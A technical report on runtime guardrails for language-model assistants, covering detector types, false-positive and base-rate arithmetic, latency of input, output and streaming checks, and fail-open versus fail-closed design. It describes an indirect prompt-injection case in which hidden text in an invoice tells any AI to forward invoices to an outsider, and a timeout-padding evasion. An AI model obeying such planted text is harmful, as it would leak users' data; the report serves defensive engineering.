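# Delay, false blocks and tuning in runtime security controls for language models

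## What a runtime control decides and how it can be wrong

A runtime control, also called a guardrail, is software that inspects a language model's inputs, outputs or tool calls while the model is in use and can change what happens next. It is separate from the model's safety training, so a company can add a control to a model it did not build and change the control without retraining the model. Microsoft's Foundry documentation defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls, each of which specifies a risk to detect, where to scan for it, and how to respond if it is found.

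Companies add these controls because safety training alone does not hold up against people who work at getting round it, which is the reason *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives for putting a separate classifier in front of the model. But the classifier has only text to go on, and the same words can come from an attacker or from someone writing a security manual, so it blocks some harmless requests and lets some harmful ones through. On an ordinary assistant, where nearly all traffic is harmless, most of the requests that a fairly accurate classifier flags will be harmless.

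### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find the latest invoice from a supplier and email a summary to her manager. The assistant consists of a language model, a document search and an email tool. A control can act on the user's input, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the model's output.

An input check runs before the model receives the user's message. It can look for a harmful request, personal data, or a jailbreak, which is wording meant to bypass the model's safety training. According to *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's project page for its open-source guardrail library, such a check can reject the message or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. The employee's message is harmless, so it goes through.

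The assistant then retrieves the invoice, which contains text the employee did not write. That text could include a line, in white type on a white background, instructing any AI system to forward all recent invoices to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. No check on the employee's message could have caught it, because her message was harmless. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* therefore lists a separate kind of check that filters retrieved documents before they reach the model. Microsoft scans documents, emails and web pages for hidden instructions, whether they arrive in the user's input or in a tool's output. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, point out that the danger shifts from leaked data to unwanted actions when an assistant has tools.

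The unwanted action would happen at the tool call, where the model proposes to send an email. If the hidden line has worked, the recipient is now a stranger. A control can inspect the recipient and the body before the email is sent.

The answer that the employee reads comes last. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) groups answers and tool calls as outputs. Output checks can stop attacks that looked harmless in the prompt, but they use more computation and time than input checks because they have to wait for the model and then process more text.

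A control that checks one of these places does not cover the others. In an example from Microsoft's Foundry documentation, an agent's guardrail checks for violent content in the user's input and the final answer but not in tool calls. This guardrail completely overrides the one on the underlying model, so nothing scans what passes between the agent and its tools. Adjusting thresholds would not help, because no detector scores that content.

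### Score, threshold and action

When people say that a classifier "blocked" a request, they combine three steps. A detector gives the content a score or label. A threshold or policy turns that result into an action. The application carries out the action or fails to.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents a free service for detecting harmful text and images, separates a detector's score from the decision to block. The service returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. It flags a still from a war film, scoring it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A film archive would presumably show the image anyway, though an app for small children would not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration when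 it upgrades the underlying model, so a threshold that works for one version may be wrong for the next.

A control can also use one score to choose among several actions. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a runtime system for AI agents that compares an agent's intended action with known bad examples. The system warns when the text-matching score reaches 5.0 and blocks the action when it reaches 8.0. An action that scores 6 goes ahead and is logged. If the operator lowered the blocking threshold to 6, the system would block the same action, even though the detector had not changed. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful content but also flags or blocks more that is harmless.

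The division is most explicit in the Agent Control Specification, an open standard that Microsoft published for agents. Classifiers and other services supply evidence, a policy returns a verdict, and the host application enforces it. In Microsoft's example, which fits the invoice case, a policy forbids email to recipients outside the company, the agent proposes such an email, and the verdict is "deny". The host application still has to block the email. How it should react also depends on whether the input or the output was blocked. In Pydantic's agent library, a blocked input leads to a polite refusal, whereas a blocked output raises an error, because the model has already produced text that nobody should see and the calling program must decide what to do.

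Controls mostly do one of four things: allow, redact, escalate or block. A control that allows content passes it on unchanged, as with the employee's original message. A control that redacts removes or masks one part and passes on the rest, as when it replaces the bank account number on the invoice with a placeholder before the model receives the text. A control that escalates hands the decision to a slower or better-informed judge, such as a second detector or a person, so an email to an unfamiliar address waits until the employee confirms it. A control that blocks stops the content or the act altogether, so the email with the stolen invoices is never sent. Several products also use labels such as "warn" and "annotate", which amount to allowing the content and keeping a note.

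The same finding can lead to different actions, depending partly on which control is chosen. Databricks, a data-platform company, offers one guardrail that replaces personal data with placeholders and another that blocks any request containing it. Timing also limits the available actions. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets a control ask for confirmation only before a tool runs. After the tool runs, the control can pass on the result or alter it, but can no longer deny the call.

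### Kinds of detector

Fixed rules match keywords, patterns or lists. A typical rule in the Strands documentation finds numbers in the format of a US Social Security number and replaces them with a marker. Rules take almost no computation to run and behave predictably, but they miss paraphrases.

Small classifiers learn from labelled examples to sort text into a few classes. They range from logistic regression on word frequencies to compact neural networks such as DistilBERT, and they can recognise attacks whose wording no rule covers. They also learn chance patterns in their training data. Shire and Kim inspected their logistic regression and found large weights on words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden", which also appear in many harmless prompts.

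Some developers instead fine-tune a language model to act as a guard. The best-known example, Meta's Llama Guard, labels inputs and outputs using a list of hazard categories. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that such a model judges a command to delete every file on a machine by the surrounding text, when what matters is that the deletion is irreversible.

A general language model can do the same job without special training if a developer prompts it for a verdict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares general models used as judges in this way with specialised guards. With one such prompt, AlignmentCheck, the judge sees the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action serves a goal that the user never set. This suits the invoice attack well, because the forwarding email is suspicious only when compared with what the employee asked for.

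An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal states while that model generates. It needs no separate pass over the text, but its operator needs access to the model's internals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system from the AI developer Anthropic in which a probe monitors every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade with two thresholds, and the gap between them determines how much the second, more expensive stage adds to the running cost.

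### Four outcomes, five rates

Any detector either flags a request or lets it through, and the request is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
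| Harmful | 950 correct flags | 50 misses | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 correct passes | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates describe this table, and most confusion about them comes from the denominators.

- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 950 in 1,000, or 95%.
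- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 9,990 in 999,000, or 1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 10,940 in 1,000,000, or about 1.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 950 in 10,940, or 8.7%.

A false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of harmless requests, not that 1% of its flags are wrong. In this example, more than 91% of the flags are wrong. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this detector labels 99.0% of requests correctly, while one that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly.

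The table describes the detector, but the effect on users depends on what the policy does with flagged requests. If it blocks them all, the 9,990 daily false alarms become false blocks. If it only logs them, users with harmless requests notice nothing, but all 1,000 harmful requests reach the model, including the 950 that the detector flagged.

### Why a low base rate swamps the flags

For every harmful request the assistant receives 999 harmless ones. One per cent of 999 is about ten, so each harmful request arrives together with roughly ten false alarms, while the harmful request itself contributes at most one correct flag. With D for the detection rate, F for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate:

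precision = (b × D) / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

A flag from this detector is still informative. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one, so a flag raises the chance that a request is harmful from 0.1% to 8.7%. A flagged request is still probably harmless because so few requests are harmful to begin with.

By the same formula, reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching more attacks does. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, because that rate applies to 999,000 requests and the detection rate to only 1,000. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through nearly the same case, with 100,000 interactions, 0.1% of them attacks, and a defence that stops 90% of the attacks. Precision rises from 8.3% to 47.4% when the share of harmless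 interactions wrongly interrupted falls from 1% to 0.1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

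Tests of detectors tend to hide the problem, because the people who build test sets include plenty of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The invented detector, with nothing about it altered but the traffic, would perform as follows:

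| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000,000 | False alarms per 1,000,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Precision also falls this way in real detectors. Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of their strongest classifier drops from 0.893 when there are nine harmless inputs for each attack to 0.070 when there are 999, the same ratio as in the example of the invented assistant.

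The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same when the traffic changes, and it may not. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied the share of harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks, one detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. An assistant for security engineers will see more of these lookalikes than one for recipe questions. Operators also seldom know their base rate precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends stating precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests confining checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more concentrated. If the same detector checked only the office assistant's emails to outside addresses, and 1% of those were malicious, about half of its flags would be correct, but everything else would go unchecked.

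Adding checks, by contrast, increases the share of harmless requests that are flagged. The 1% in the running example covers a whole request. If each of the four places had its own detector with a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors were independent, about 3.9% of harmless requests (about 39,000 a day) would set off at least one detector. In practice the errors are probably not independent, which would make the total smaller. Agents can read many tool results in one task, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged result as well as the rate for single results.

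## Where the delay comes from and how system design reduces it

Each extra check also adds delay, and on an assistant where 999 in 1,000 requests are harmless, nearly all of that delay falls on legitimate users. Its length depends as much on where the check runs in the pipeline as on how fast it runs. A 400 ms check adds 400 ms if the model has to wait for it to finish, but may add very little if both run at the same time.

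### What the wait consists of

added delay = network time + queueing + detector computation + waiting for text

Network time is the time spent sending text to a detector on another machine and getting the result back. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha et al., 2026) reports 100 to 300 ms for commercial moderation services, a figure from its review of earlier work, not its own tests. An operator can avoid this delay by running the detector inside the application. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho et al., 2026) runs three small neural networks in the same web application that handles users' requests.

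Requests queue when they arrive faster than the detector can process them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of a guard model on a single accelerator chip, with inputs capped at 4,096 tokens (the words and word pieces a language model reads and writes). When the load increased from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median delay rose from 19 to 25 ms, while the 99th percentile rose more, from 77 to 104 ms. The invented assistant averages about 12 requests a second. If each request goes through four checks, its detectors together receive about 46 calls a second, and more at busy hours.

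Computation time depends on the kind of detector and how much input it processes and output it generates. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a rule-based check that searches prompts for sensitive patterns took 0.24 ms on average. Guard models usually take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The one in *Persona Guardrail* generates a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time processing the prompt. Generating an explanation as well would take longer, but the application does not have to wait for it. The guard in *Protect* (2025) outputs its label first, at a median of 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images, and then generates an explanation for the log.

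Waiting for text affects only output checks, because a detector cannot check a sentence that the model has not yet written. A faster detector does not shorten this wait, which can last several seconds and is then by far the largest of the four parts of the delay.

### Checks in sequence and side by side

When checks run one after another, their delays add up. When they run side by side, only the slowest counts:

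in sequence: T = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

in parallel: T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Three input checks of 20, 60 and 180 ms take 260 ms in sequence and 180 ms in parallel. Removing the 60 ms check would save no time if the checks run in parallel. Parallel checks use more computation, because all three run even when the 20 ms check would have blocked the request. They also cannot use each other's output. If one check masks personal data and another should receive only the masked text, the masking has to come first.

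Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, apply the sum to a whole request with external guards on both sides of the model:

total time = input check + model + output check + 2 × network time

If the output check starts only when the model has finished, the user sees nothing while the answer is being written. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. Most chat products instead stream the answer, showing each piece as it arrives. For these products, a more useful measure is the time to first token, the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer.

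NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports response times for a chatbot built on a 70-billion-parameter model. Over 215 interactions, the average response took 0.91 seconds without guardrails. Content-safety checks on the input and output raised the average to 1.29 seconds, adding a jailbreak check raised it to 1.36, and adding a topic check as well raised it to 1.44. NVIDIA concludes that the first layer adds the most delay and later ones add little. But the first layer consisted of two checks, and the output check could run only after the model had answered. NVIDIA was also testing its own product, and it does not name the hardware.

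### Why averages mislead

Suppose a 20 ms check sends 6% of requests to a second check that takes 400 ms. The mean delay is 20 + 0.06 × 400 = 44 ms, but no request has that delay. Of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests, 940,000 are delayed by 20 ms and 60,000 by 420 ms. Since more than 5% of requests go through the second check, the 95th percentile is 420 ms. If the first check sent on only 4%, the mean would fall only to 36 ms, while the 95th percentile would fall to 20 ms. The 99th percentile would still be 420 ms. This is why engineers report tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests, at more than one percentile.

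Running checks in parallel shortens the typical wait, but each added check makes it more likely that a request will meet a slow one. If three checks each exceed 200 ms once in 100 requests, independently of one another, the share of requests delayed beyond 200 ms is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. At one million requests a day, that is about 29,700 requests. If all three checks run on the same overloaded machine, they will tend to be slow at the same time, and the share will be closer to 1%. Delays affect a larger share of agent tasks, because each task can involve many checks. With one such check before each of ten tool calls, nearly 10% of tasks would meet at least one slow check, again assuming independence.

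Ahmed and colleagues' measurements show that the slowest requests can take much longer than the headline figure. Their abstract gives 37.6 ms "end-to-end", but this is the sum of the component times for their fastest version. When they timed the same version as a whole, including data conversion and scheduling work on the graphics processor (GPU), the median was 42 ms, the mean 55 ms and the 99th percentile 285 ms. They timed only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two and could easily be quite different in another run.

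### Checking the input before or during generation

In the simplest design, the application holds the user's message until the input check has passed it. If the check takes 400 ms and the model then needs 300 ms to produce its first token, the user sees that token after 700 ms. A blocked request never reaches the model, so the system wastes no computation on a reply. Harmful text can reach the user only if the check misses the request. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) favours this arrangement partly because it works in front of any model, including one the operator can reach only through another company's service.

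The application can also start the check and the model together. If it holds the answer until the verdict arrives, the first token appears after max(400, 300) = 400 ms, and the user still sees nothing if the request is blocked. The model writes about five tokens in the 100 ms between its first token and the verdict. For flagged requests, the application discards these tokens and the work of processing the prompt. With the detector from the running example, this happens 10,940 times a day, or on 1.1% of traffic. Saving 300 ms on every other request is usually worth that wasted work.

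The wasted output stays small only if the application stops the model as soon as the verdict arrives. If the model finishes every flagged answer, at 500 tokens each, it writes about 5.5 million useless tokens a day. An application could show the text immediately instead of waiting for the verdict, and cut it off if the check blocks it. In this example, that would save the user another 100 ms, but the user would see five tokens of each blocked answer.

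Some checks cannot run at the same time as the model. A control that redacts the input has to finish before the model reads it. Tool calls must also wait until the checks finish. In the invoice example from the previous section, the application could discard an unfinished answer, but it could not recall an email that the assistant had already sent.

### Checking the output as it grows

An output check that waits for the complete answer has the most context to judge by. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls this full detection and contrasts it with partial detection, which judges an unfinished answer. If the application holds the text until a full check is done, no unchecked text reaches the user. But the user then has the 10-second wait for a 500-token answer, and the model writes every answer in full, even those the application goes on to block.

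Checking in chunks is the usual compromise. The application collects a set number of tokens, runs the detector on them, releases them if they pass, and starts on the next chunk. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token buffer delays the first words by 4 seconds and a 20-token buffer by 0.4 seconds, plus the time for the check. But 20 tokens give the detector little context. "Heat the mixture to 60 degrees and stir for an hour" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making a poison. If a later chunk shows that it is a poison, the user will already have seen the chunks that passed.

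If the detector reprocesses everything written so far with each new chunk, it processes 25,500 tokens for a 1,000-token answer split into 20-token chunks. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a monitor designed to avoid this repetition by processing only the newest token at each step. NVIDIA's guardrail library instead carries over the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. With 200-token chunks, its detector processes 1,200 tokens for the same answer, but it can miss harm that builds up over a longer stretch.

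The model does not have to stop while the detector works. *SentGuard* (2026) compares three arrangements on simulated replays, with a detector that takes 36 ms. A single check at the end adds 36 ms. Stopping the model for each of 16 checks adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. In SentGuard's own arrangement, the detector judges the text so far while the model writes the next sentence. With g for the time of one check, c for the time the model takes to write a chunk and n for the number of chunks:

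added delay = g + (n − 1) × max(0, g − c)

As long as the model takes longer to write a sentence than the detector takes to check one, only the final check adds delay, so the total is again 36 ms. At 320 tokens a second, the model gets slightly ahead of the detector and the total rises to a little over 100 ms. These figures exclude the wait for the first sentence. Because checking overlaps with writing, the model has already written some or all of the next sentence when one fails, and the application discards that extra text.

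Whether a detector can keep up depends on how fast the model it monitors writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports 3.7 ms per decision for a 1-billion-parameter guard on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. That is 37.5% of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needs to write one token, but only 3.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. If an operator switches to a faster model, a guard that previously added no delay may start to slow the answer.

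The application can also show text before checking it, which adds no delay. However, the user can then read and copy harmful text before the application removes it. If the application stops the model, the computation spent on the text written so far is wasted. This design makes little sense for tool calls, because the harm is done before the detector returns a result.

### Reading the model's own activations

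An activation probe uses internal states that the model computes anyway. Khatri and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a maximum:

total time = max(model, probe)

The probe has 12.6 million parameters and monitors a model with 8 billion. It ran in under 1 ms, while generation typically took 50 to 500 ms, and the paper describes the added delay as negligible. But the paper does not name the hardware used, and the probe makes only one judgement, based on the model's state at the end of the prompt.

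Monitoring every token adds more delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal states of Qwen3-8B at each step. It takes about 2.3 ms per generated token, including extracting those states, copying the results to the main processor and synchronising the two processors. Over 500 tokens, that adds 1.15 seconds. The maximum formula holds only if none of this work delays the next token. *PGuard* (2026) tests monitoring under more realistic conditions, with eight simultaneous requests on L20Z GPUs, inputs of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens, and describes the overhead as small.

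A probe that reads the end of the prompt can block a request before the user sees any output. One that reads every token can stop an answer partway, but by then the user has seen the earlier part unless the application held it back. Either way, the model must process the prompt before the probe can run, so even a blocked request uses some computation. *COGNIT-Guard* raises this as an objection to probes.

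### Streaming modes in three products

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure's content filter and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails all let developers choose whether to check text before or after the user sees it. Amazon and Microsoft check first by default. NVIDIA shows the text first by default once a developer has turned on streaming for output checks.

| Product and mode | What the user can see | Redaction |
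|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | Only chunks that have passed | Masking available |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Harmful text until the scan finishes | No masking |
| Azure, default | Only chunks that have passed | Text passes or the filter blocks it |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | Harmful text until the signal arrives, within about 1,000 characters | The application must remove text already on screen |
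| NeMo, `stream_first: False` | Only chunks that have passed | Text passes or the stream ends |
| NeMo, `stream_first: True` (default) | Each chunk before its check | None for text already sent |

According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, masking is unavailable only in asynchronous mode, which sends text before the scan finishes. A company that relies on Bedrock to hide account numbers would therefore lose that protection if it switched to asynchronous mode to reduce delay. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters. At roughly four characters a token, this is about a quarter of a second of text, so the detector runs often and each check covers little new text.

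Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that Azure's asynchronous filter will send a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is some 250 tokens, or 5 seconds at 50 tokens a second. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for song lyrics, and the filter stops the stream with a notice covering characters 65 to 1,056, which the user has already received. The application is responsible for removing that text, and Microsoft charges for the tokens the model wrote before the filter stopped it. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* gives less careful advice. It passes on users' tip to switch to the asynchronous filter because Azure's answers arrive in big chunks, which happens because the default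 filter checks text before it is displayed.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the default chunk at 200 tokens. Its low-latency example uses 50 tokens and its safety-first example uses 300, or 1 second and 6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. NVIDIA's descriptions of the default mode conflict on when the user receives the text. The configuration page shows the buffer filling to 200 tokens before the user receives any of them, but *Stream Smarter and Safer* says the user receives tokens as the model generates them, while the buffer fills separately. At the same speed, the wait for the first words differs by 4 seconds, so a developer should measure it before relying on either description.

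### Comparing published delays

Published figures for single detectors range from a fraction of a millisecond to several seconds, and much of the spread comes from the test conditions. *COGNIT-Guard* reports 45.78 ms on an Ascend 910C processor for one request at a time and 6.64 ms per item in batches of 64. The smaller figure describes capacity rather than the delay for each request. If it is the batch's total time divided by 64, each request waited about 425 ms for its result. At the invented assistant's average of 12 requests a second, collecting 64 requests would take more than 5 seconds before the detector started.

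Hardware can matter even more. AgentGuard is an open-source control for systems with several agents. Its documentation page, *Latency and deployment modes*, gives a design target of 15 ms at the 95th percentile. It reports a measured delay of about 2 to 3 seconds per message on an ordinary processor (CPU), but elsewhere gives about 1 second. Neves and colleagues' much smaller networks average about 50 ms on a CPU. They estimate that a general language model doing the same job on that machine would take about 400 times as long, or about 20 seconds.

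| Detector | Test conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | Single thread, 10,000 runs, simulated model | Mean 0.24 ms; 99th percentile 0.40 ms with one redaction |
| Monitor in *ADTGuard* | Qwen3-8B, checked at every token | 2.3 ms per generated token |
| 1-billion-parameter guard in *Predict, Don't React* | One H100 GPU | 3.7 ms per decision |
| Guard model in *Persona Guardrail* | One accelerator, up to 4,096 tokens, 50 requests a second, no network | Median 25 ms; 99th percentile 104 ms |
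| Fastest version from Ahmed and colleagues | Tesla T4 GPU, batch of 1, 100 prompts | Median 42 ms; 99th percentile 285 ms |
| *COGNIT-Guard* | Ascend 910C, batch of 1 | Mean 46 ms |
| Three small networks from Neves and colleagues | Intel Core i7-13700F CPU, inside the application | Mean about 50 ms |
| Neural classifier in AgentGuard | CPU | 95th percentile about 2–3 s |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the detectors, because latency depends on how it is measured. A detector's mean latency on an idle machine will look better than its 99th percentile under load, and a guard that takes 40 ms to check a one-line question may take far longer on a 4,000-token document. To choose between two detectors, an operator would need to run both on the same hardware, at peak load and with inputs as long as those in production.

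### Timeouts, failing open and failing closed

A timeout is the longest time an application will wait for a check. When it expires, or when the check returns an error, the application has to act without a verdict. A control fails open if the application then lets the content through, and fails closed if the application blocks it.

If the operator gives each of the three parallel checks from the earlier example a timeout of 200 ms, about 29,700 requests a day will time out on at least one check. About 30 of them will be harmful. Failing closed would refuse them all, blocking nearly three times as many harmless requests as the running example's detector flags by mistake. Failing open would let the 30 harmful requests proceed with at least one check missing. Since the detector already misses 50 harmful requests a day, failing open seems the better choice.

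But this assumes that timeouts happen at random, and an attacker can cause them on purpose. Detectors generally take longer on longer text. If the application lets messages through when the detector times out, an attacker who discovers this can pad every attack into a very long message. A limit on input length helps, as does an alert when timeouts rise.

Failing open suits checks that guard against small or reversible harm, such as one that keeps a recipe assistant on topic, while failing closed suits checks on irreversible actions. If no verdict arrives on the email with the invoices, the assistant should not send it, though it can still show the employee her summary. Timeouts can also differ, since an email can wait 2 seconds for a check, but a 2-second delay before every chat answer is a nuisance.

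There are also options in between. AgentGuard can run with its rules alone, so an application could fall back on them when the neural classifier is too slow. The application could also turn off its tools and keep answering questions, or ask the user to confirm an action.

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows what can happen when a classifier fails and nobody has decided in advance how the system should respond. Cloudflare's bot-management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and website owners write rules that block traffic based on the score. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which filled the model's configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally lists about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's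 limit of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that routes traffic, to a new one, and the two failed differently. The new proxy crashed on the file and returned error pages for any traffic that depended on bot management. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, observed errors when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate requests. The old proxy returned no errors but gave all traffic a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while websites whose rules did not use it were unaffected. Traffic was largely back to normal about three hours later, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file.

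Other Cloudflare services failed in ways that better suited their purpose. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed, so people whose logins failed saw an error page instead of the application. Email Security kept delivering mail after it lost a source of sender reputation data. It caught less spam for a while, but Cloudflare reports no critical effect on customers.

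An outage of the same length, 3 hours and 10 minutes, would affect about 132,000 of the invented assistant's requests. A system that fails closed would refuse all of them, while one that fails open would let through about 132 harmful requests, 125 of which the detector would normally have caught.

The zero on Cloudflare's old proxy caused false blocks because customers' rules treated it as a sign of a bot. In OpenAI's moderation service, a high score means harm, so an application that replaced missing scores with zero would let all the affected content through. It is safer to record the score as missing and define a separate action for that case. Engineers can test that action by deliberately switching off the detector.

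## How delay, refusals and fallbacks affect users

Users see what a control does to the conversation, but not the detector's score. If the application waits for an input check or holds back the answer, the first words arrive late. If it checks the answer in chunks, the text can stall partway. If it shows text before checking it, a paragraph may vanish while someone is reading it. The control may also refuse the request, leave a gap where it removed an account number, or pass the request to a weaker model.

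A user who sees a refusal, a gap or vanishing text can tell that something intervened, and can rephrase or complain. A delay looks the same as a slow network. If the application switches to a weaker model without announcing it, the user just sees a mediocre answer and may rely on it without knowing that a better one was available.

### Waiting for an answer in a chat

Research on older computer systems produced three rules of thumb: a response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within 1 second keeps the user's train of thought intact, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* whether such limits still hold for language models. They gave 240 US adults three writing or advice tasks and an assistant built on GPT-4o. The first token appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds,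 depending on the group, and the rest of the text streamed at the same speed for everyone.

The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how much they trusted the answers. The group with the shortest delay gave the lowest ratings for thoughtfulness, at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. It also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

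This is not a good reason to welcome slow safety checks. A check does not make the answer more thoughtful, and Tan and colleagues warn that deliberately slowing answers without telling users can be deceptive. They also paid participants to finish the tasks, so the experiment could not show how many people would have given up without payment.

Usage logs are better evidence on that point. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. A model's answers took longer on days when its provider was busy, for reasons unrelated to the question. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Nearly all the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the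 median wait for both complete answers was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

The same paper covers 4.38 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. The median reply took only 6 seconds to arrive in full. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, the chance that the user sent another message was 1.4 percentage points lower for the second-fastest tenth and 2.2 points lower for the slowest, so most of the drop here came between the two fastest tenths. The effect was clear for GPT-3.5 models, but for GPT-4-class models the estimate based on congestion was indistinguishable from zero. Users may also stop because the answer was good, so the end of a conversation is not necessarily a failure.

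These results give little support to a 10-second limit for chat. Tan's participants rated answers about equally thoughtful after 9 and 20 seconds. compar:IA's visitors tolerated waits well beyond 10 seconds, while WildChat's users became less likely to continue at much shorter waits. The studies cannot confirm or refute the 0.1- and 1-second limits, because Tan's shortest delay was 2 seconds and WildChat's logs record only whole seconds. A typical input check adds less than half a second, which is smaller than any difference Tan tested.

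### Text that arrives all at once, stalls or disappears

An output check that holds the whole answer makes the text appear all at once as well as later. compar:IA's logs contain an accidental test of how this affects users. From March 2026, to save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer to a repeated question, choosing at random between a replay and a new answer. A software quirk made the replays fill the screen in a median of 0.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had won or lost votes both as new answers and as replays. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it was replayed. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed version superficial or incorrect.

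Unlike a replay, a buffered answer appears after the user has already waited, perhaps for 10 seconds. Many replays also appeared next to an answer that was still streaming, which made the contrast obvious. The penalty was smaller, but still present, when both answers were replays. An application that checks complete answers could display them at a readable pace, though this would lengthen the wait. Chen and colleagues recommend testing paced display for stored answers, and the same test would suit buffered ones.

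The closest cited evidence on text that arrives in chunks is an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line. A 200-token chunk is much longer than a line, and the pause before the next one may last several seconds, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how users judge a stalled answer.

Having text withdrawn differs from being refused because the user knows that an answer existed. In Microsoft's song-lyrics example, the user has received about 170 words by the time the filter stops the stream. If the model takes about 5 seconds to write them, someone who reads four words a second has read only 20. If the application then clears the screen, most of the text that disappears is text the user has not read. The user may wonder whether it was dangerous, false or under copyright, and may already have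 copied some of it. Neither Tan's nor Chen's study measured how people react to this, so an operator who chooses to display text before checking it cannot use their results to estimate how users will react when it is removed.

### Voice assistants and long agent tasks

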